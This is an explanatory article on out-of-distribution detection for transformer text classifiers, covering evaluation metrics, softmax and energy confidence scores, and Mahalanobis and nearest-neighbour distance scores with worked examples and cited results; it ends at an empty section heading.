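# Out-of-distribution detection methods for transformer language models

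## What counts as unfamiliar text, and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the examples a system is meant to handle. Suppose a bank's customer-service assistant must sort every message into a topic such as balances, transfers or lost cards. If a customer writes that she has had chest pains since morning and asks whether to take a second dose of her medicine, the assistant will sort that message into a banking topic too, and she may get instructions for freezing a card. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, describe the same failure in a personal-finance assistant. They call out-of-scope questions inevitable, since most users do not know exactly what an assistant can do.

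An OOD detector gives each input an OOD score, which is higher for more unfamiliar inputs. When the score passes a cutoff, a customer service assistant can decline, ask the customer to rephrase, or hand the conversation to a person. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this check should run before the assistant writes a reply, because answering an unsupported question uses computing time and the answer may be unreliable. They also count the opposite error, in which a detector that is too strict turns away customers with ordinary requests.

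### The parts of a transformer that a detector uses

Most current language systems run on a transformer, a type of neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vectors. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it, so "card" in "lost card" and "card" in "birthday card" end up with different vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. BERT-large, which *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) uses for comparison, has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers each, so a ten-token question produces 240 vectors. A detector that compares whole inputs needs a single vector for each input, called an embedding. Its designer either uses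 a particular token's hidden state or averages several.

The model's output layer converts hidden states into logits, one raw number for each possible answer. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing pieces of text from very large general collections. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Casanueva and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to add an output layer for the task and then adjust the entire model. For the bank, that layer would have one logit per intent (the field's term for what the user wants done).

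Encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words during pretraining, and each token's hidden state reflects the text on both sides of it. Much of the research on OOD text uses encoders fine-tuned as classifiers. Generative models such as GPT-2 and Llama predict each token from the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole input. Their logits cover the vocabulary instead of a list of intents. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that many existing detectors assume a classifier, which generative models lack.

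### Familiar relative to a reference set

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the reference examples that define what the system is meant to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Hofmann and colleagues define an input *x* as OOD when p_ID(*x*) < ε, where p_ID is the distribution that produced the reference examples and ε is a small cutoff. For real text p_ID is unknown, so a detector uses a score in its place. The score should put inputs in the right order but does not have to be a probability.

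This definition does not depend on the model's pretraining data. Any large model's pretraining data include a lot of text like the question about chest pains. The question is OOD for the bank because the bank's reference set contains nothing like it, and it would be ID at a clinic.

Whoever draws the reference set therefore decides which answers count as correct, and every figure in the literature inherits that decision. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*, a 2020 paper on recognising intents from few examples, first treats all 150 intents of a standard dataset as ID and then only the 15 intents of a single domain such as banking, while the out-of-scope test questions stay the same. Li and colleagues go further with the same dataset and make its travel questions ID and its banking questions OOD, although the original labels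 both as supported. Even swapping the two sides of a test changes the outcome. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a score from a language model separated two collections of sentence pairs, MNLI and RTE, with an AUROC of 0.68 when MNLI was the reference and 0.81 when RTE was. (AUROC, which the last part of this section works through, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.)

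OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the reference set. Far-OOD inputs come from another domain or task. In one test by Li and colleagues, the reference set holds sentences from movie reviews and the OOD inputs come from a German–English translation corpus. Near-OOD inputs are unsupported requests from the same domain. For example, the same researchers divided 77 kinds of banking query into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones. A score based on distance from the reference examples reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the translation text and 0.70 on the unsupported banking queries. Near and far are matters of degree, and travel questions fall somewhere between them when the reference set is banking questions.

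Distance alone does not identify what has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which help to predict the label, and background ones, which do not. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because it belongs to a class the system has never had. Moving a sentiment classifier from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise while "movie" is replaced by "book". The split is a simplification, since both often change at once, but it predicts which detectors work. With five news topics as ID and 36 others as OOD, a classifier's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.79 and a language-model score reached 0.60. With movie-review sentences as ID and Yelp business reviews as OOD, confidence reached 0.58 and the language-model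 score reached 0.99.

A detector can be more sensitive to a change in wording than to a change in intent. Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 supported banking queries without altering their intent. The distance score that had an AUROC of 0.70 on unsupported banking queries separated the rewordings from the originals with an AUROC of 1.00. These detections are false alarms for a bank that wants to know which requests it can serve, but useful to a team watching for changes in how customers write.

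### Unfamiliar, wrong and harmful

A classifier can still answer correctly on an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, separated the problem of predicting whether a classifier will err on an input from that of predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution. In the 2021 experiments on movie-review sentences and Yelp reviews, the RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled 93.8% of held-out movie sentences and 94.4% of the Yelp reviews. All the Yelp reviews counted as OOD, so a system that refused them would have discarded mostly correct answers. Accuracy can also drop on a new dataset, as when a classifier for sentence pairs fell from 90.1% on its own dataset, SNLI, to 67.5% on RTE.

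Any label a classifier assigns to an input with an unsupported intent is wrong, because the correct label is not among its options. Classifiers also mislabel some familiar inputs. The sentiment classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained mislabelled 11.9% of test reviews from the same source as its training data.

Being unfamiliar is also different from being harmful. Typical out-of-scope queries in the collection by Larson and colleagues are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", which are harmless. A thief with a stolen password can ask for a transfer in the same words as the account's owner, so a detector with banking queries as its reference is unlikely to give that request a high score. To distinguish safe from unsafe conversations, developers train a classifier called a guard model.

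### How researchers build a test

To test a detector, researchers need inputs they already know to be ID or OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), built their tests from existing datasets because earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. For some tests, they paired two datasets, using full-length amateur film reviews from IMDB as ID, and product reviews and snippets by professional film critics as OOD. For others, they held out classes of a single dataset, training a classifier on 15 of 20 discussion groups and using messages from the other five as OOD. Their detector, which relied on the classifier's confidence, reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on the review pairs and 0.75 on the discussion groups.

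Both constructions have drawn criticism. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* objects to pairing datasets from different tasks, since users usually know what a system is for and seldom send it input for another task. Pairs within one task can also be too easy to tell apart. A simple classifier that uses only word counts, trained on examples from both datasets, had an AUROC above 0.96 on all twelve of the paper's pairs that differ mainly in source, so vocabulary alone was enough to separate them.

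Larson and colleagues object to using held-out classes as out-of-scope data because these classes form a few coherent topics that differ substantially from the rest, whereas real out-of-scope questions are scattered. They instead collected out-of-scope questions from crowd workers, who wrote in the same style as for the supported intents. Only about 69% of the questions from prompts aimed at out-of-scope topics were out of scope, and some mislabeled questions remained after checking. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, found a request for today's weather forecast labeled OOD although the dataset has a weather intent, so a detector that correctly accepts the request is scored as wrong.

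Holding out classes also makes results depend partly on chance. Podolskiy and colleagues randomly split the seven intents of a small dataset, SNIPS, and saw results drop markedly whenever one of two easily confused intents was held out and the other was not. Researchers therefore repeat the random split. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024), for instance, keeps 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and runs each setting five times.

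Four datasets recur throughout this literature:

- CLINC150, by Larson and colleagues, has 22,500 short requests to an assistant, covering 150 intents in ten domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests.
- Banking77, by Casanueva and colleagues, has 13,083 customer queries in 77 intents, all within banking and so fine-grained that a failed top-up and a reverted top-up count separately.
- 20 Newsgroups has 1,000 messages from each of 20 Usenet discussion groups. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) page warns that they include subject lines and signatures, and that about 4% are cross-posted, so a message from a held-out group can also belong to a supported one.
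- SST-2 has sentences from movie reviews with human judgements of their sentiment, and is one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a collection of English-understanding tests.

### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 messages in 100 are ordinary, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The standard measures look at how well the scores separate the two groups, and eight inputs are enough to show how they work:

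| OOD score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Suppose four OOD inputs score 4, 5, 7 and 8, while one ID input scores 6 and three others score below 4. Pairing each OOD input with each ID input gives 16 pairs. The OOD inputs with scores 4 and 5 each score higher than three ID inputs, and those with scores 7 and 8 score higher than all four. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Many papers print this as 87.5.

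AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs flagged, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. In this example, its height is 0.5 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.125 + 0.75, again 0.875. Some papers give familiar inputs the higher score. Their results are still directly comparable, because reversing the sign of the scores and swapping the two groups leaves the AUROC unchanged.

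A running system needs a cutoff, and AUROC does not supply one. With the same detector and scores, different cutoffs produce different errors. If the bank wants to catch every OOD input, it must flag every score of 4 or more, including the ID input that scored 6, and so it turns away 25% of its legitimate customers. If it wants to accept every ID input, it can flag only scores above 6, and so it misses 50% of the OOD inputs, those with scores 4 and 5.

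FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the error rate on one group of inputs when the detector handles 95% of the other group correctly, and papers differ on which group is which. Hofmann and colleagues set the cutoff so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper on images, defines it the same way. Li and colleagues use FPR95 for the share of valid requests that the detector rejects when it catches nearly all OOD inputs, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* calls this quantity FAR95. In the example, where 95% of four inputs can only mean all four, Hofmann and colleagues would report 50% and Li and colleagues 25%.

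The two error rates also differ on full-size data, where Podolskiy and colleagues report both. On CLINC150, a simple word-count classifier scored by its confidence flags 31.7% of ID requests when set to catch 95% of the OOD ones, and lets through 43.9% of OOD requests when set to accept 95% of the ID ones. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On ROSTD, another dialogue dataset with OOD questions, a convolutional network beats the word-count classifier on the first measure (22.2% against 30.5%) and loses to it on the second (32.5% against 25.8%), though the network's figures vary by about six points between runs.

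Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither measures precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Suppose the bank receives ten times as many ID messages, with the same spread of scores. The AUROC is still 0.875, and the cutoff that catches every OOD input still flags 25% of ID messages. But the detector now flags ten ID messages along with the four OOD ones, where before it flagged only one. For this reason Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). An AUPR figure means little without the proportion of OOD inputs in the test.

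## Scoring an input by a classifier's confidence

The simplest OOD scores reuse a classifier that the system already needs for its main job. Once the bank has fine-tuned an encoder such as BERT to sort messages by intent, a short formula turns a new message's K logits (z_1 to z_K, one per intent) into a single OOD score. This method doesn't require collecting OOD examples, and it doesn't change the classifier or its accuracy.

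### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the probability of the classifier's top class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max_k [ exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ]

The OOD score is 1 − MSP, where MSP is the maximum softmax probability. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The MSP is therefore 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94, and the OOD score is 0.06.

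Softmax probabilities sum to one and no class means "something else", so the classifier divides 100% of the probability among banking intents even for the message about chest pains. Ordinary training does not teach it to spread that probability evenly, which would give each of 77 intents about 1.3%. Training only requires the classifier to tell the known classes apart, so it can use any features that do this. If the words "lost" and "card" are enough to separate lost-card messages from questions about balances and transfers, then "I lost my library card" gets a high lost-card logit and low logits for the other intents because it contains both words.

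The exponential in softmax magnifies the top logit's lead. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives the top class a probability of 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. A classifier can therefore give a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar input, a failure researchers call overconfidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

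In the same experiment, MSP separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher confidence than the noise and detection depends only on how the inputs rank. The ranking becomes less reliable as the unfamiliar text gets closer to the training text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and then ran it on other writing. On tweets, its average confidence was 81% and the AUROC was 0.80. On weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, its average confidence was 93% and the AUROC was only 0.61.

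*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had reported a similar limit for images. Rejecting inputs with a low softmax probability helped somewhat, but it did not filter out "fooling images", which researchers construct to get a confident label.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input can make a ReLU network arbitrarily confident in its prediction. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region. The gaps between logits then grow linearly with the multiplier, so the top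 probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs.

The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit and that the network's layers are piecewise linear. Text inputs can't grow this way because each token's starting vector comes from a fixed table, and BERT's smooth GELU units and attention aren't piecewise linear. The theorem is therefore only a reason to be suspicious of a text classifier's confidence.

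### Temperature scaling

One way to soften overconfident probabilities is to divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Larger values of T flatten the probabilities, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.94 at T = 1, 0.74 at T = 2 and 0.41 at T = 10.

Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities but does not necessarily improve detection. With two classes, the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, so changing T does not change the order of the inputs or the AUROC. With three or more classes, the order can change. For example, suppose one input has logits (10, 8, 0) and another has logits (10, 7, 7). At T = 1 their MSPs are 0.88 and 0.91, so the first looks less familiar. At T = 10 they are 0.46 and 0.40, so the second does. At a high temperature,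 the score depends on the top logit's average lead over all the other classes, whereas at T = 1 its lead over the second-highest logit matters most.

ODIN, an image detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combines temperature scaling with a small change to each input's pixels, which tends to affect the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. Its designers set both the temperature and the size of the pixel change using an OOD dataset, but a developer who cannot predict the unfamiliar inputs has no such dataset. The pixel step also has no direct equivalent for text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount.

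### The energy score

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, and changing the temperature cannot recover it. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4) have the same gaps, so they give the same probabilities at every temperature, even though the second set is much larger.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, found a use for it. They treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised density over inputs and classes together:

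p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the total over all possible inputs and classes equal to one. Adding up the classes gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = Σ_k exp(z_k) / Z. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels Z and returns the ordinary softmax, so this reading agrees with the probabilities the classifier already gives. Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every input and cannot affect their order. Taking the logarithm, dropping Z and reversing the sign leaves the energy:

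E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A low density means a high energy, so higher again means more unfamiliar. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, applied this score to ordinary classifiers with no extra training. Their formula includes a temperature, −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T), but when they raised T from 1 towards 1,000 the familiar and unfamiliar images became harder to separate, so they recommend T = 1. (They also train classifiers on auxiliary outliers to widen the energy gap.)

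| Logits | Sum of exponentials | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 58.3 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| 8, 5, 4 | 3,184 | 0.94 | −8.07 |

If every logit for a second input is 4 higher than for the first, every exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the maximum softmax probability (MSP) but lowers the energy by 4. The energy score therefore ranks the first input as more unfamiliar, while the MSP ranks the two equally. In general, E(x) = log MSP(x) − max_k z_k.

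### When the size of the logits is informative

This identity holds for any logits, so it cannot prove that energy outperforms softmax when a system sorts user requests, although *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) presents it as a proof. Energy ranks inputs better only if familiar inputs get larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

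Liu and colleagues argue that training should leave ID inputs with lower energies than OOD inputs. For each labelled example, all of which are ID, training raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others in proportion to the probability each class currently receives. If the logits move from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −1, −1), the energy falls from −1.10 to −2.09. The argument is plausible but loose, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all of an input's logits leaves those probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers could therefore assign the same probabilities to every input and still produce different energies.

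Energy often detects OOD images better than softmax confidence (MSP) does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an ID photograph and an OOD picture of a house number received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of ID images, using energy instead of MSP reduced the average share of OOD images accepted across six image sets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on two of the six sets it was lower for energy than for MSP.

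Grathwohl and colleagues' own tests give more reason for caution. They trained an image classifier whose logits also modeled the density of the inputs, then compared that density with the same model's MSP on four OOD sets. MSP detected OOD inputs better on all four, scoring 0.89 on house numbers, compared with 0.67 for the density.

The size of the logits can also mislead. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found that unfamiliar images activate a few units in the layer just before an image network's output far more strongly than familiar images do, which can raise the logits and make the unfamiliar images look familiar. When every unit was capped at a level that 90% of ID activations stay below, the energy score accepted an average of 31% of OOD images, down from 58%.

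Another distortion arises because, according to *TriScore* (2026), some classes receive larger logits than others across all ID data, regardless of the evidence for a particular input. If "transfer" were such a class at the bank, any message resembling a transfer request, supported or not, would tend to get a low energy. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

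For text, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, compared the two scores on RoBERTa-large classifiers and found almost no difference on average (an AUROC of 0.941 for MSP and 0.940 for energy). Energy did much better with the 20 newsgroup topics as ID, where it accepted 15.8% of OOD inputs and MSP accepted 30.5%. It did slightly worse than MSP on the two sentiment datasets and a set of questions sorted into six types. A developer with many classes has some reason to try energy, but the large gain appeared on only one dataset, and the number of classes may not be the cause.

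### What pretrained transformers changed

Before BERT, confidence was a poor way to detect OOD inputs for many text classifiers. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how much pretraining improved it. They trained several kinds of model to classify the sentiment of movie-review sentences from SST-2, then computed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on held-out sentences and on five OOD collections: newsgroup messages, image captions, two sets of sentence pairs (RTE and SNLI) and the English half of a translation corpus. The older models included one that only counts words, an LSTM (which reads a sentence one word at a time) and a convolutional network (which looks at short runs of words).

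| Model | Accuracy on SST-2 | Mean AUROC | ID sentences flagged when 95% of OOD text is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.6% | 0.542 | 88.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec vectors | 87.5% | 0.493 | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe vectors | 84.8% | 0.725 | 63.1% |
| BERT-base | 91.9% | 0.881 | 33.0% |
| BERT-large | 93.6% | 0.884 | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6% | 0.887 | 43.0% |

Several of the older models were no better than guessing, and some were worse. On newsgroup messages, the word-count model had an AUROC of 0.17, so it was usually more confident about the sentiment of a post on motorcycles or space than about the sentiment of a film review. RoBERTa-large reached 0.90 on the same messages. The LSTM classified more sentences correctly than the word-count model but was worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, so better accuracy does not explain the improvement.

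Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety and amount of pretraining data may help, and perhaps the way transformers learn from unlabelled text. They don't think the amount of data is a full explanation, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens, while the GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion.

By these figures, MSP is a usable but weak detector for text. Even BERT-large, which has the lowest error rate in the table, would reject nearly a third of in-distribution inputs to catch 95% of the OOD ones. All five OOD datasets are also far-OOD, which is easier to detect.

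MSP is still the usual baseline, and in 2021 *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* called it hard to surpass. On fine-tuned text encoders, however, distance in embedding space has become the stronger baseline. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores at a cutoff that accepts 95% of ID inputs. On average, MSP accepted 35.0% of OOD inputs and energy 34.7%, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 7.3%. The advantage shrank when they held out one class of a dataset as the OOD set. On newsgroup topics, the AUROC was 0.764 for MSP and 0.772 for Mahalanobis distance.

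### What the scores require

All of these scores need class labels. A company with a million unsorted chat logs cannot compute an MSP until someone has defined the intents and labelled examples of each.

Confidence scores also need a classification head (the output layer for the task), which generative models lack. A developer can apply the same formulas to the vocabulary logits of each generated token and average the results, but this measures uncertainty about the next word, not about which intent an input expresses.

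Finally, these scores require access to the classifier's numerical outputs. If a provider returns only the chosen label, a developer cannot compute any of them. If it returns the probability of every class, the developer can compute the MSP and can also rescale the temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. The developer cannot recover the energy, however, because softmax removes the overall size of the logits. Putting log-probabilities into the energy formula instead of logits gives zero for every input.

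## Scoring an input by its distance from known examples

Distance scores compare an input's embedding with the embeddings of the reference examples, without using the classifier's output layer. If the encoder places questions about lost cards close together and the message about chest pains far from all of them, the detector can use that distance as its OOD score. Some distance scores need no class labels, so the company with a million unsorted chat logs can use them.

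### The Mahalanobis detector

Euclidean distance treats every direction in the embedding space alike. But reference embeddings usually spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the same distance can be common in one direction and very unusual in another. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance relative to the spread in each direction.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and the reference examples centre on (0, 0) with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the centre, but the first is one standard deviation out and the second is four. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16.

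Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector for any trained classifier:

1. Run the N training examples through the classifier and keep each one's embedding f(x), the vector that enters the output layer.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences: Σ = (1/N) Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, where y_i is the class of example i. The matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
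4. Invert the matrix.
5. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and take the smallest as the OOD score:

M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Only the last step happens while the system is running. If the bank later adds an intent, it can compute one more mean and update the covariance without retraining the encoder, as Lee and colleagues did with new classes of images.

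The method assumes that each class's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance, so their clouds have the same shape and orientation. Lee and colleagues justify this by a link to softmax. Under this assumption, the log density of class c is −½ times the squared distance to μ_c, plus a constant. Expanding the square produces a term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x), which is the same for every class and so cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in f(x), like the output layer of an ordinary classifier. A softmax layer can also sit on top of embeddings that aren't Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the embeddings might be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned images to the class with the nearest mean under this distance, and the accuracy matched that of the softmax classifier.

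The term that cancels is the information a confidence score loses. Add a second class centred on (6, 0), with the same variances and as many examples, and a softmax classifier that fits the two classes exactly:

| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to nearest mean | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
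| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 0.99 |

The second coordinate does not help separate the classes, so the classifier does not use it. It assigns the same confidence to (0, 2) as to the centre of the first class, although almost no reference examples lie that far out.

Lee and colleagues tested a classifier of small photographs, using pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. They reached 96% only by also combining distances from several layers and adjusting each image's pixels, much as ODIN does. Text can't be adjusted this way, so the plain score is a better guide to how much of the method's benefit carries over to text.

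### One mean, and a background to subtract

Without labels, a developer can compute a single mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0 from all the reference embeddings and score an input by its distance from μ_0. This assumes that the reference embeddings form one cluster. If they form two equal-sized clusters, at −3 and 3 on a line, the mean is 0, and an input at 0 gets the lowest possible OOD score even though no reference example is near it.

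The one-mean distance has a second use. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the class-based score often fails on near-OOD inputs, and proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance:

RM(x) = M(x) − (f(x) − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_0)

The subtracted term measures the input's distance from the whole reference set, ignoring classes. Unusual phrasing may move a supported request away from its own class and from the whole set by similar amounts. The subtraction removes this shared part, so the remaining score depends mainly on how well the input fits a particular class.

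The subtraction can also remove evidence that a detector needs. In the two-class example, the background mean is (3, 0) and its variances are 13 and 0.25. The point (0, 2) has a relative score of 16 − 16.7 = −0.7, the same as the class centre (0, 0). The point (3, 0), halfway between the classes, scores 2.25 and ranks as the most unfamiliar of the four. Here the relative score ranks the points in the same order as MSP. It should therefore work better on unsupported requests that fall between known intents than on text that differs from all of them in the same way.

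*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) briefly notes, in a review of earlier work, that the relative score becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the two scores across 44 image classifiers. At a cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images, the relative score accepted 41.8% of OOD images on average and the ordinary score 42.5%.

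### Cosine distance and nearest neighbours

Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the embeddings after each is divided by its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a Euclidean distance of 5 and a cosine distance of 0. The OOD score is the input's smallest cosine distance to any reference embedding, or to any class mean if the detector has labels. The method assumes that an embedding's meaning depends on its direction and not its length. Using class means also assumes that the embeddings in each class point in roughly the same direction.

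The kNN distance makes no assumption about the shape of the embedding distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every training embedding to length 1 and store it. The detector scales a new input's embedding the same way and returns its k-th smallest Euclidean distance to the stored embeddings. Between vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so with k = 1 this score ranks inputs exactly as the smallest cosine distance does. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier's unscaled embeddings.

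A small k makes the score sensitive to stray examples, because one mislabelled message in the reference set can make every similar message look familiar. A large k can exceed the number of examples in a class. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for a dataset of ten image classes and 200 for one with a hundred classes of 500 training images each. CLINC150 has only 100 training requests per intent, so with k = 200 even an ordinary request's k-th neighbour would belong to another intent.

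The detector still needs reference examples from every region where valid requests occur. It also weights all directions equally, so it lacks the correction for spread that gave (2, 0) and (0, 2) different scores.

Sun and colleagues compared kNN and Mahalanobis on the same image classifier, at a cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images. Averaged over five OOD sets, kNN accepted 29% of OOD images and Mahalanobis 38%, but the results varied widely between sets. On house numbers, Mahalanobis accepted only 9% of the images and kNN 28%. On a set of scene photographs, Mahalanobis accepted 84% and kNN 48%.

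The main drawback of kNN is the memory it needs. Storing the 15,000 training requests of CLINC150 as BERT-large embeddings takes about 15 million numbers, or 61 megabytes at four bytes each, and a million chat logs would take about 4 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis detector for CLINC150 stores 150 means and one matrix, about 5 megabytes, and does not grow when the developer adds examples to existing intents. An exact kNN search also compares each new input with every stored embedding. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for nearest-neighbour search, and note that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of items.

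Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, tried to cut this cost for text. Their method, NNK-Means, replaces the stored examples with a smaller set of cluster centres. Ordinary k-means assigns each example to one centre, while NNK-Means rebuilds each example as a weighted mixture of several nearby centres, with no negative weights. The OOD score is the error left over when the method tries to rebuild a new input in the same way. They tested it on embeddings from a fine-tuned sentence encoder, with half of the classes of 20 Newsgroups and Banking77 as ID:

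| Score | AUROC, 20 Newsgroups | AUROC, Banking77 | AUROC, CLINC150 | Seconds to score CLINC150 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.814 | 0.923 | 0.979 | 7.01 |
| k-means | 0.819 | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.72 |
| NNK-Means | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.732 | 0.926 | 0.978 | 0.64 |

NNK-Means stored 2,000 centres for CLINC150 instead of 15,000 examples and ran more than ten times faster than kNN. Plain k-means was nearly as fast and about as accurate, so clustering of any kind seems to provide most of the gain. Mahalanobis distance was just as fast and matched the others on the two intent datasets, but scored eight points lower than kNN on newsgroup messages.

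### How the estimates go wrong

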